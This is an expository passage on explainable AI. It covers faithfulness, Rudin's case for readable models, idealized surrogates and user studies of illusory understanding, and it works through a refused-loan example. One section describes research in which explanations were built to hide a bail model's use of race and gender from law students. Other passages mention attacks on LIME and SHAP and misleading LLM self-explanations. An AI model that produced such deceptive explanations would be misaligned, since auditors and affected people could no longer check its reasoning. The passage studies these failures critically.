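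An explanation that seems arbitrary may also be what people need. When Ribeiro and colleagues found that their text classifier relied on the word "Posting", the explanation looked arbitrary because the classifier was in fact relying on an arbitrary word. A shopper who learns that a detector relies on meaningless words has good reason to ignore the detector.

Naveed and colleagues think faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for helping people make sense of a decision, but they warn against persuasive explanations with no basis in the model. They propose judging an explanation by two properties. "Model-fit" is whether people can use it to understand and check how the system decided, and "world-fit" is whether it ties the decision to evidence they can assess for themselves. Some participants in their study suggested combining a short written explanation with a few highlighted words.

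### Doubts about the word itself

Longer lists may be a sign that people are using one word for several things, as Lipton argued about "interpretability" in his 2016 essay. People want interpretable models for different reasons, such as trust, fairness, learning about causes, or confidence that a model will work in new conditions. They also use the word for different properties. It can mean that a person could work through the whole calculation, that each part of the model has an intuitive meaning, or that researchers understand how the training procedure behaves. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues later used the same three senses to classify transparent models.

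A linear credit model with ten thousand inputs can be interpretable in some of these senses but not others. Each weight may belong to a familiar input, and mathematicians understand the training procedure well, but nobody could do the whole sum in their head. Lipton wanted anyone who calls a model interpretable to specify what they mean, but he did not want researchers to abandon the word.

He was still critical of the field in 2023. Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Explain to Question not to Justify*, quote him calling interpretability perhaps "one of the most confused topics in all of machine learning". He complained that papers claim to address trust, insight, fairness or causality with methods that are hard to connect to these aims, and that half of them just produce feature importance scores.

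More precise vocabularies exist, but they divide the subject further. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 50 surveys of the field and adopted separate definitions of explicability, explainability and comprehensibility, among other terms. Under these definitions, a lender makes its model explicable by letting people inspect its properties, and explainable by presenting those properties in a way people can understand. For the model to be comprehensible, people must also be able to interact with it, by exploring it step by step or correcting it.

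Biecek and Samek instead propose dividing the research into two parts. One, which they call BLUE, focuses on human values such as fairness and trust. It is for customers, patients and other lay users, who typically want simple explanations. The other, RED, focuses on validating models. It is for developers and researchers who look for faults and want explanations that are faithful to the model. The names come from computer security, where a red team attacks a system and a blue team defends it.

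Biecek and Samek argue that BLUE concerns dominate recent surveys and hold RED research back. For example, reviewers often demand studies with a wide range of users, even for tools that only developers will see. They also deny that each decision has one true explanation for methods to approximate. They recommend combining several partial explanations, just as the blind men in the old story, who each touch a different part of an elephant, can identify it only by pooling what they felt.

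The division helps to explain why researchers make incompatible demands, but refused loans do not fit it well. A loan applicant is a lay user, yet a simple explanation is useless to her if it is false. In the US, the CFPB requires lenders to give the actual reasons in refusal notices, even though these go to ordinary customers. Biecek and Samek list actionability as something that RED audiences want, but an applicant who hopes to reapply needs it as much as a developer does. They acknowledge that many applications involve both perspectives to some extent.

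### Letting the purpose rank the properties

Defenders of combined definitions can reply that the properties need no fixed order, because people can rank them once they know what an explanation is for. "Explainable" would then work like "roadworthy". Inspectors check different things on a bicycle and a lorry to decide whether each is safe on the road. Meske and colleagues apply this idea to a loan officer, who might need feature scores for a regulator and a written explanation of the same decision for the applicant.

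An auditor who wants to know whether the lender's model treats recent immigrants fairly needs faithfulness and completeness most, so the full table of eight rows suits her well. The points rule is shorter, but it gets one row wrong, and many recent immigrants will be in that row. Plausibility matters little to her and could even get in her way, because she is looking for unexpected results.

The applicant, by contrast, wants to know how to get a loan next time. The lender could write: "You would have been approved with a longer credit history and either lower debt or a higher income." This is short, contrastive and actionable, and it leaves out most of the table but nothing she needs. A letter that mentioned only debt and income would be just as short, but it would omit credit history, which she also needs to know about. Her purpose therefore helps to settle which omissions are acceptable.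 Meske and colleagues leave that question to experts and the organisation. The explanation must still be faithful, because a letter about job changes would lead her to work on the wrong problem.

The reply therefore works for both purposes, but only if everyone agrees on what the explanation is for. Martens and colleagues list five purposes of explanations, including making people more likely to accept and adopt an AI system. If the lender writes to applicants mainly to reduce complaints, plausibility comes first, and the false letter about job changes might serve that purpose better than a true one. The false letter fails the applicant's purpose, but the meaning of "explainable" does not settle whose purpose should prevail. A legislature can settle that by requiring lenders to give their actual reasons, which is a decision about what lenders owe the people they refuse.

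## Can an inaccurate explanation give real understanding?

The false letter about job changes is an easy case, because nothing in it describes the lender's model. Surrogates are harder to judge. The linear model that LIME fits to the lender's scores agrees with the black box in seven rows out of eight, but it wrongly treats the black box as a weighted sum of its inputs. An applicant who relies on the surrogate therefore believes something partly false about why the lender refused her. Critics conclude that she has only a feeling of understanding. Defenders reply that physics students are in much the same position when they learn gas laws that no real gas obeys exactly.

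### The rationalization objection

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) writes that explanations "must be wrong". She argues that a surrogate completely faithful to the black box would equal it, so the owner could use the surrogate and discard the original. She adds that a surrogate that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and someone who cannot tell which explanations are wrong cannot trust any of them.

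A surrogate can also match a black box's predictions while using different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS's scores that depended on race, and alleged that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can produce similar scores to one that does not. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not depend on race beyond those correlations. She suggests calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

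Babic, Gerke and colleagues applied the objection to medicine in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021). They argue that post hoc methods produce rationales that may have no causal connection to a black box's output, and that doctors who read them gain "ersatz understanding", a false impression of understanding the system better. They make an exception for researchers, who may use many different approximations to generate hypotheses and then test them. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, call post hoc methods "insincere-by-design" and argue that people often cannot plan around the reasons these methods give.

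Defenders of the understanding-based account call this the rationalization objection and restate it as an argument:

1. A surrogate computes a different function from the black box.
2. A surrogate is imperfectly faithful, so its outputs sometimes differ from the black box's.
3. An explanation with both of these faults probably does not give a significant degree of understanding.
4. Surrogates therefore do not give a significant degree of understanding.

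In this version of the argument, a surrogate may give some real understanding, but too little to serve people's purposes. That is a weaker claim than Babic and colleagues make. The defenders reject the third premise. They accept the first two, since LIME fits a linear model because the black box is too complex to read.

Rudin's slogan also needs a qualification, because an explanation such as "The model refuses everyone with a short credit history" can be true but incomplete. Her argument applies to explanations that try to reproduce a black box's behaviour with something simpler.

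### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin would rather avoid the problem by using a model that people can read. Her main example is a set of rules that a program called CORELS learned from criminal records in Broward County, Florida. The rules predict that a person will be arrested within two years if any of these is true:

- he is a man aged 18 to 20;
- the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences;
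- the person has more than three prior offences.

The rules predict no arrest for everyone else. They are about as accurate as COMPAS on the same data, though COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. With so many factors, more than half of the COMPAS surveys will contain at least one error if clerks mistype 1% of the entries.

Rudin denies that readable models are generally less accurate when the data consist of meaningful features, such as age or debt. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on the same data. The team improved its predictions far more by reading the results to find and correct faults in the data.

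She considers two rules for high-stakes decisions. The first would forbid a black box if a readable model performs equally well. The second, weaker rule would require an organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are at the same task. She accepts that readable models can take more computation and expertise to build, and that companies profit from keeping their models secret.

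Babic and colleagues share her doubts about surrogates but expect black boxes to be more accurate at some tasks, such as recognising images. For many medical devices, they would rely on clinical trials and not require an explanation. But if a system decided which patients received scarce dialysis machines, they would accept lower accuracy to get a readable model, because patients are owed a fair procedure.

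Rudin's argument is strong for lenders, whose data mostly consist of meaningful features. If a readable model predicted defaults as well as the black box, a lender would have little reason to offer applicants an approximation of the black box instead. But her argument does not settle whether approximations can give understanding, which still matters where no readable model performs well enough.

### Surrogates as idealized models

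The reply to the third premise starts from idealizations, falsehoods that scientists deliberately put into a model to bring out what matters. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure and volume to its quantity and temperature. It treats molecules as taking up almost no space and not attracting one another, which is false of every real gas. The van der Waals equation corrects for this and is more accurate, but the simpler law works well at low pressure and high temperature, and a student who learns it understands gases better than before.

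Biologists use more extreme idealizations. Vampire bats that have fed will regurgitate blood for hungry neighbours, which is puzzling if natural selection favours selfish behaviour. In one model, bats play a repeated game in pairs, and do better in the long run if they help those who help them. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. These assumptions are false of bats, but they remove the effects of chance that would otherwise hide the benefits of sharing.

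Both models work differently from the things they represent, and both make some inaccurate predictions. These are the two faults in the third premise, yet scientists gain significant understanding from both models. Defenders of surrogates conclude that the premise is false. They also identify three features that help distinguish a useful idealization from a mistake, and argue that LIME has all three.

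A useful idealization makes a model simple enough for people to follow, as LIME does by replacing a network with a short sum. It also shows which factors make no difference. The ideal gas law sets the attraction between molecules to zero, and a competent user understands that this attraction can be ignored. LIME similarly greys out the parts of an image that had little influence on the output. In one case, it showed that a program for telling wolves from huskies relied on snow in the background. Finally, a useful idealization isolates the pattern people want to know about. LIME ignores the effects of drastic changes to an input because small changes are easier for an applicant to make.

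The defenders acknowledge that these features are only weak evidence, since an obviously false model can be simple too. They count in a surrogate's favour only if it also succeeds in other ways, such as by predicting accurately. The defenders admit that many current uses may not meet this requirement. For example, LIME and SHAP, a method based on Shapley contributions, often identify different input features as the most important to the same output.

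They argue that users of surrogates are otherwise in roughly the same position as scientists, who also have to judge their models by how well they predict. But a lender can run its model on any application it likes, while a biologist can't rerun the evolution of bats, so the lender has less excuse for leaving an approximation untested.

*Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) disputes the comparison with science more generally, arguing that the assumptions behind explanation methods go beyond scientific simplification and differ from one another as much as rival paradigms do. Even if that is right, a lender can find out whether a particular surrogate would mislead an applicant.

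### Adding up the reasons for a refusal

Suppose the lender explains the refusal by sending the applicant these attributions: 0.30 for high debt, 0.25 for low income and 0.05 for a short credit history. Each is how much her score would fall if she removed that drawback alone, so the attributions have zero infidelity for single changes.

The applicant naturally adds them up and expects lower debt and a higher income together to reduce her score by 0.55, to 0.35, which is low enough for approval. The table compares her predictions with the model's actual scores.

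| Drawbacks she removes | Predicted score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| Short history | 0.85, refused | 0.85, refused |
| High debt | 0.60, refused | 0.60, refused |
| Low income | 0.65, refused | 0.65, refused |
| Short history and high debt | 0.55, refused | 0.20, approved |
| Short history and low income | 0.60, refused | 0.40, approved |
| High debt and low income | 0.35, approved | 0.60, refused |
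| All three | 0.30, approved | 0.20, approved |

The explanation is exactly right about each change made alone but wrong about the outcome of every pair. It would lead her towards the only pair of changes that would fail and away from the two that would succeed. Including her original application, it gets five of the eight outcomes right, no better than answering "refused" every time.

The figures mislead her because the model can refuse her for either of two reasons, and her short history appears unimportant until she has removed the other reason.

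The additive explanation went wrong because it ignores interactions between drawbacks, just as the ideal gas law ignores attraction between molecules. The gas law's omission causes little error at low pressure, and the explanation's omission causes none if she changes only one thing. If she changes two, however, the interactions decide the outcome. No single change would get her the loan, so any successful plan takes her outside the narrow range in which the explanation works like an idealization.

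A different approximation can have different faults. The linear surrogate that gave more weight to applications like hers is less accurate about single changes. It predicts that a longer history alone would bring her score to about 0.71, when the true figure is 0.85. But it correctly predicts approval for the two pairs of changes that work, though it still wrongly recommends lower debt and a higher income.

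### Sullivan's test for idealizations

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, argues that falsehood alone cannot make an explanation deceptive, since useful models also contain falsehoods. She contrasts the gas law, which is one such useful model, with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the Dutch model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres, but let nitrogen from farms travel much further. This simplification put too much of the blame on farms, and the modellers had to abandon it.

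Her framework separates successful idealizations from deceptive explanations by asking researchers to examine an explanation in stages:

- its purpose, such as understanding a decision or getting a better one next time;
- the kind of idealization it uses, and why that kind suits the purpose;
- the values behind that kind of idealization, and the rules that test whether the explanation lives up to them;
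- how the explanation appears to the people who receive it.

An idealization fails if it falls short at any stage or if the stages do not fit together. An explanation can pass every mathematical test and still fail if its recipients misunderstand what it is for.

To try out the framework, Sullivan assumes that explanation methods are meant to produce "minimalist" idealizations, which distort only what makes no difference to the result. The concept comes from the philosopher Michael Strevens. She proposes three rules for testing whether a method does this. In the rules, b is the black box and e is the explanation model.

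| Rule | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Map | b(x) = e(x) for every input x, so the two models always give the same output |
| Elimination | b(X − Y) = b(X) for every set of features Y that the explanation treats as irrelevant, so removing them from the input X leaves the decision unchanged |
| Prob | The probability that the explanation satisfies another rule is above a chosen threshold |

The lender's points rule fails map because it gets one row wrong. With 87.5% agreement, it would pass prob at a threshold of 80%, but Sullivan doubts that 80% is enough for an explanation meant to give the causes of a decision. She thinks a probabilistic rule may be suitable for finding faults in a model.

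The refused loan shows a weakness in elimination. An explanation that names only debt and income passes, because the applicant would still be refused with a longer credit history. One that names only her short history also passes, because she would still be refused with lower debt, a higher income or both. The two explanations share no reason, and she could not learn from either how to get the loan. Sullivan suggests that an explanation may need to satisfy both map and elimination. An example that satisfies both is "The model refuses anyone with a short credit history, and anyone with both high debt and a low income".

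Sullivan finds "widespread idealization failure" in current methods. In one comparison she cites, even the best method agreed with the black box only about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse, so these methods fail the map condition. She knew of no experiment that directly tested the elimination condition. But other researchers had built models for which LIME and SHAP failed to reveal the most influential feature, which suggests that the methods do not reliably satisfy the elimination condition.

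Counterfactual explanations can fail even when each one is true of the black box, because a method has to select a few from many, and the right selection depends on the purpose. If a lender refused an applicant mainly because of her sex, useful advice on reapplying has to leave that out, because she cannot act on it. Sullivan accepts this omission if the lender presents the counterfactual as advice, but presenting it as the reason for the decision conceals discrimination.

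Advice must also account for how features affect one another outside the model. An applicant may be able to build a longer credit history only by borrowing, which increases her debt. According to a review that Sullivan cites, most methods for generating such advice do not represent these connections.

Her verdict depends on the assumption that the methods aim at minimalist idealization, and she suggests the alternative of using several models together. Chemists use two models of chemical bonds that make incompatible assumptions, because each captures something the other misses. An auditor could similarly combine LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals. This might also make deception harder, since attacks designed against LIME did not work on SHAP, although some designed against SHAP affected LIME. Researchers would still need a way to weigh conflicting explanations, and several at once might overwhelm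 a lay reader. In the loan example, though, adding the two smallest counterfactuals to the additive figures would be enough to show the applicant which pairs of changes work.

### Defences of post hoc explanation since 2024

Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, proposes a standard called "bounded factivity", which means truth within acknowledged limits. Under this standard, an approximation can give scientists real understanding if they know where it departs from the truth, state the conditions under which it holds and test its predictions. Oh defends methods that capture meaningful patterns in a model, and excludes those that do no better than assigning importance at random. This restriction is substantial, because many popular methods did no better than chance in 2024 research that he cites.

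Oh also argues that readable models themselves simplify the world, so people who accept them should not reject surrogates just for simplifying a black box. The parallel is less convincing for someone who wants to know why a lender refused her a loan. A surrogate can give the wrong reason for her refusal, whereas the points rule, if the lender uses it to make decisions, gives the true reason even if it predicts defaults badly.

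Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) reply to Babic and colleagues in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*. They point out that people rely on human experts' explanations even though these often do not match how the experts reached their judgements, and they ask why AI explanations should meet a higher standard. One answer is that a hospital can sometimes choose a model whose reasoning it can inspect step by step, an option it does not have when hiring doctors.

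Hatherley and colleagues cite a study of radiologists looking for lung lesions as evidence that approximations help people. Radiologists who saw maps of the image regions that had influenced the AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only its output. This does not show that they understood the AI better, since people can make better decisions without learning a model's reasons, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of highlighted punctuation. Hatherley and colleagues also cite a study in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would respond to changes in its input. This is better evidence of understanding, because the ability to make such predictions is part of understanding a model.

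In a footnote, Hatherley and colleagues discuss a manager who rejects a proposal and blames the budget, when he is really worried about his own role. A lack of money may be a good reason to reject the proposal, but finding the money would not change his decision. They concede that such a justification cannot reliably guide action. The additive explanation is just as unreliable for an applicant who fixes her debt and income.

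In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) describe a further limit on what explanations can do. Scientists check a model's reliability by comparing its predictions with real outcomes, and an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model. Neither check shows whether the model reaches its predictions in the way that the world produces the outcomes. Oh and Jin argue that this would be true even if the model were perfectly reliable and the explanation perfectly faithful.

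Even with a perfect model and a perfect explanation of it, a lender would not know whether a short credit history causes people to default. The lender would have only a hypothesis to test with other evidence. Similarly, explaining the diagnostic model in Watson's example would not show what causes Jack's disease. The comparison with the gas law therefore supports surrogates only as a way to understand the model. According to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, users often mistake such explanations for insight into the world itself.

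### What an idealized explanation must disclose

Sullivan wants explanations to make clear to users that they are idealizations. Physicists already know roughly where the gas law fails, but a loan applicant has no such training. If the lender warned her only that its figures are approximate, she would not know which conclusion to distrust.

The lender should therefore state the range within which its explanation holds, as Oh recommends, and correct any error that could change what the applicant does. It could write: "Each figure shows the effect of one change alone, and no single change would have been enough. You cannot add the figures together. We would have refused you even if you had lower debt and a higher income, because your credit history is short." This would make the misleading explanation accurate, though limited. Rudin could accept the figures as a summary of the model's predictions,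 so much of the dispute over this letter would be only about whether to call them an "explanation".

A lender whose model has many features cannot list every error in a surrogate. It can report how often the surrogate was wrong in a sample of cases, but an applicant who learns that a tenth of explanations are wrong still doesn't know whether hers is one of them, which is the problem Rudin raises. A better approach is to test the advice before giving it. If the lender plans to suggest that she lower her debt and raise her income, it can easily run an application with those changes through the black box first.

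The understanding-based account also needs this kind of accuracy, because it says an explanation conveys causal patterns that its recipient can use. An applicant who adds up the three figures does the sum correctly, but the model contains no such additive pattern, so she understands the effect of changing one thing but misunderstands the effect of changing two.

Faithfulness is therefore part of understanding, at least for the patterns the recipient will rely on. An explanation can omit or even misrepresent the network's calculations without harming an applicant who only needs to know which changes would get her approved. Completeness conflicts with understanding more than faithfulness does, because each added detail makes an explanation harder to follow. The rationalization objection holds against any surrogate that is wrong about something its recipient will act on, but not against surrogates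 in general.

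## Do people understand the system when an explanation seems clear to them?

Suppose the lender sends the applicant its three additive figures for debt, income and credit history to explain the refusal. Anyone who adds them up will expect the wrong pair of changes to get her the loan. The applicant would probably still say she understands the refusal, because the explanation is short and debt and income are reasons she would expect a lender to have.

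Researchers often evaluate an explanation method by asking people how clear or satisfying they found it, as Naveed and colleagues did with their online shoppers. This would be an easy and adequate test if people's impressions were reliable. But people sometimes feel that they understand a system when they do not, and only experiments can show how often this happens.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

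Most people think they know how a zip works until they have to explain it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described this in 2002 as the illusion of explanatory depth. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, they taught participants to rate their understanding on a seven-point scale, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener. They wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of these, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings fell after they wrote their explanations.

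People overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta, so general overconfidence does not account for this. One likely reason is that people who can name a device's main parts assume they also know how the parts work together. Another is that they have no clear idea of what a complete explanation would contain, so they cannot tell how much they are missing, whereas they know at once whether they can name a capital city.

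*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* offers a more charitable reading, in which people may be less deluded about their understanding than they seem. Someone who asks how a wireless speaker works while trying to connect a phone to it wants instructions, not an explanation of short-range radio waves. Similarly, people may rate how well they understand what a zip does, which they understand well, and discover only later that the researcher meant the mechanism. Rozenblit and Keil trained participants to use the rating scale, which makes this confusion less likely but does not rule it out. An applicant who tells the lender that she understands its model may also mean only that she knows what the model is for.

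Receiving an explanation may strengthen the illusion of understanding. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* notes that learners seem particularly prone to overestimate their understanding when someone explains something to them. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* says that people may think they already know what they could easily get from a search engine or an AI system, and predicts that this illusion will grow as such answers become easier to get.

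### Rating a lending model, then predicting it

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, adapted Rozenblit and Keil's procedure to AI explanations. Participants played private lenders on an invented crowd-lending site. A model predicted each borrower's risk of default from seven features, including credit history. The model consisted of 100 decision trees that vote on each case.

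Participants saw 16 loan requests at a time in a spreadsheet-like table. Cells were red if their values raised the predicted risk and blue if they lowered it. Participants could point at a cell to see its Shapley contribution, load other requests, and invent a borrower to see what the model would predict. Forty people from a university mailing list did this on a video call with a moderator, and 107 crowd workers with university degrees did it alone online.

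Everyone repeatedly rated their own understanding from 1 to 7. A rating of 4 meant they thought they understood the relative importance of the features, and a 7 meant they also thought they understood the effects of particular values and how these might interact.

| Stage | Average rating with a moderator | Average rating online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | (stage omitted) | 4.33 |
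| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After taking a test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions. In six, participants read a description of a borrower and chose which of five ranges the model's prediction would fall in. In the other two, they chose which of three borrowers the model predicted to be most or least risky. Participants with a moderator got 2.85 right on average and those online got 2.66, while guessing would give 1.86. Online participants rated their understanding higher after seeing the explanations, but once they saw their test results, they rated it lower than they had before seeing any explanation.

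Taking the test did not lower ratings significantly in either group. People could get most of the questions wrong without noticing, and lost confidence only when they saw the right answers. Sokol and Flach propose that a machine should question people about what it has explained. This would therefore work better if the machine also showed them which answers were wrong. Writing an explanation lowered ratings significantly only in the group with a moderator, whose members spent about 11 minutes on it, compared with 7 minutes in the online group.

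The test was demanding because the explanations covered individual loan requests, while the questions were about the model's general behaviour, and because Shapley contributions hide how features interact. Chromik and colleagues also didn't test anyone without explanations, so their study can't measure how much people learned from the explanations. Still, people's ratings were a poor guide to how well they could predict the model.

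### Law students and a biased bail model

An explanation can also mislead people even when it matches the model almost perfectly. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, asked 47 law students which facts about a defendant a model should use when it advises judges on bail. The students all ruled out race and gender. They thought earlier jail terms and missed court dates were the most relevant.

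The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender but not jail terms or missed court dates. They trained it on records of about 32,000 American defendants, and it predicted 83% of unseen outcomes correctly. They also produced three explanations of it, each a short set of if-then rules. Forty-one of the students saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

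| What the students saw | Agreement with the model | Students who would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules using race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules using none of these four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules using jail terms and missed court dates, but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between 9.1% and 88% is too large to be due to chance. The question was about trust rather than belief, but the students' reasons mostly concerned whether race and gender appeared in the rules, so many had presumably concluded that the model did not use them. The researchers had warned the students that the explanations showed only correlations.

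Rules that leave out race can match the outputs of a model that uses it if other facts about a defendant reveal their race. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that the match can be perfect, using a case where two features always have the same value, the model uses the forbidden one, and the explanation uses the permitted one. The explanation then predicts every output correctly but is wrong about which feature the model uses. A student who relied on the last set of rules in the table could predict the model's verdict on nearly any real defendant, but would be wrong about what would happen if only the defendant's race were different.

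Martens and colleagues describe how such an explanation creates an illusion of understanding. It matches the recipient's own idea of how such decisions should work, so she has no reason to suspect that the model works differently. Letting people ask their own questions may help. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six more students explore several explanations, including ones showing how the model treated defendants of different races and genders, and only one of the six trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish much, but *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) describes a study of 199 people in which interactive displays improved understanding of a graduate admissions algorithm more than static ones did.

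### Readable models and overlooked mistakes

Explanations can be a danger even when they show a model exactly as it is. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 crowd workers estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple model that added up weighted features. Some saw a version with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one with eight. Half of each group could see the model's actual weights, while the other half saw only the inputs and the predicted price. With one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which both versions predicted the same rounded price, so almost the only thing that varied was how they presented the model.

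Participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction, and finally gave their own estimate of the price. Those who could see the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, so by this test they understood it best. But they were no more inclined than other participants to follow it, even when following it would have made their estimates more accurate.

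The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and did not account for there being only one bedroom, so its price was far too high. Participants who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than those who could not. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 people and lower prices. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, both groups' estimates differed from the model's price by about the same amount.

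Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people overlooked the odd layout because they were busy reading the weights, and their later experiments support this. In the third, participants estimated every price before they saw any model, and those who could see the weights then corrected the model's mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants read a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. People who saw all eight weights did worst at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating ordinary prices, so an accurate display of a model can be too much to take in.

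This is strong evidence, because the experiments were large and the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. But the participants had no special training and used a very simple model. An experienced estate agent might have noticed the three bathrooms regardless of what else was on the screen.

### Does an explanation help people reject bad advice?

Many researchers hoped that explanations would help people such as doctors and loan officers decide when to follow an AI system's recommendation, by exposing bad reasons. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, point out a flaw in the evidence for this. In the earlier studies they reviewed, people made better decisions with explained recommendations than alone, but the AI was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, people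 with AI help 74.6%, and the AI alone 87.0%. In such a study, an explanation that made people follow the AI more often would have improved their results even if they learned nothing from it.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases in which the AI was about as accurate as the people. Across three tasks, 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words for the reviews or a written argument for the logic questions. Some explanations came from the AI and others from human experts.

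People with AI help were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but explanations didn't improve accuracy significantly more than showing the AI's confidence did. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. Accuracy often rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out.

In a pilot with 150 people, the harm was smaller when the display also highlighted words that supported the opposite answer. Without those highlights, someone might read the positive first sentence of a beer review and miss the complaint at the end. The researchers then tried highlighting words for both answers only when the AI was unsure, but this did not significantly improve people's decisions either.

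Someone who accepts a system's bad advice may still understand how the system works, but judge the case badly or be unable to judge it at all. Bansal and colleagues warn that tests in which people guess a model's output can be a misleading guide to how well they will make decisions with its help. Their result is evidence against the narrower claim that people who find an explanation convincing will notice when the system is wrong.

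Later work qualifies this view without reversing it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking their accuracy or logic. It proposes giving supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, on the hypothesis that sceptical users will examine them more critically. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which studies the assessment of tutoring, cites an experiment in which causal explanations helped people recognise when an AI was wrong. Misleading images were often more persuasive than errors in text, and wrong images combined with wrong text could doubly mislead people. When image and text conflicted, people were more likely to question the AI.

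The content and timing of an explanation therefore matter, and explanations do not always create false confidence. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a review of 97 user studies, found that researchers still tested explanations on people rather rarely and drew little on psychology. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* reports that user studies of trust, understanding and performance often have inconsistent results, as might be expected when they use different explanations and measure different things.

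### A score for how much an explanation teaches

A measure called simulatability gain supplies the comparison that Chromik and colleagues' study lacked. An observer predicts a system's other outputs with and without an explanation, and the gain is the difference in accuracy. An observer who is already right 95% of the time has little room to improve, however, so Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

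normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises the observer's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.86, the gain is 0.06 out of a possible 0.20. The score is therefore 0.30, meaning that the explanation removed 30% of her errors. A score of 1 means that she predicted every output correctly with the explanation, 0 means that it did not help, and a negative score means that it made her predictions worse.

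The loan applicant can be the observer. She knows that the model refused her application. Without an explanation, she guesses that it would also refuse the other seven applications in the table, and she is right about four.

| Explanation | Correct predictions out of seven | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | – |
| The three additive figures | 4 | 0 |
| "The model refuses anyone with two or more drawbacks" | 6 | 0.67 |
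| "The model refuses anyone with a short credit history, and anyone with both high debt and a low income" | 7 | 1 |

The additive figures score zero here, although they are exactly right about each single change. The points rule scores much higher, even though it is an approximation. As with other measures of faithfulness, the score depends on which altered applications the tester includes.

### Predicting a language model from its own explanation

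Mayne and colleagues used the measure on self-explanations by 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all since surpassed by newer models. Each model answered questions such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon resign, and explained its answer. The researchers then asked the model about a similar case from the same dataset, usually one that differed in one or two features. They collected 7,000 such pairs from seven datasets on health, business and ethics. They used real cases because altering records at random can produce medically impossible patients.

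Five language models acted as observers, including four of the 18 models that the researchers tested. Each observer was given the first case, the answer to it and the second case, and predicted the second answer with and without the explanation. The table gives results for six of the 18 models. The last column shows the share of explanations that Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly when given the explanation.

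| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

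Every model's explanations helped on average, with normalized gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. The smallest models gave the least helpful explanations, but beyond a modest size, larger models did not consistently give more helpful ones.

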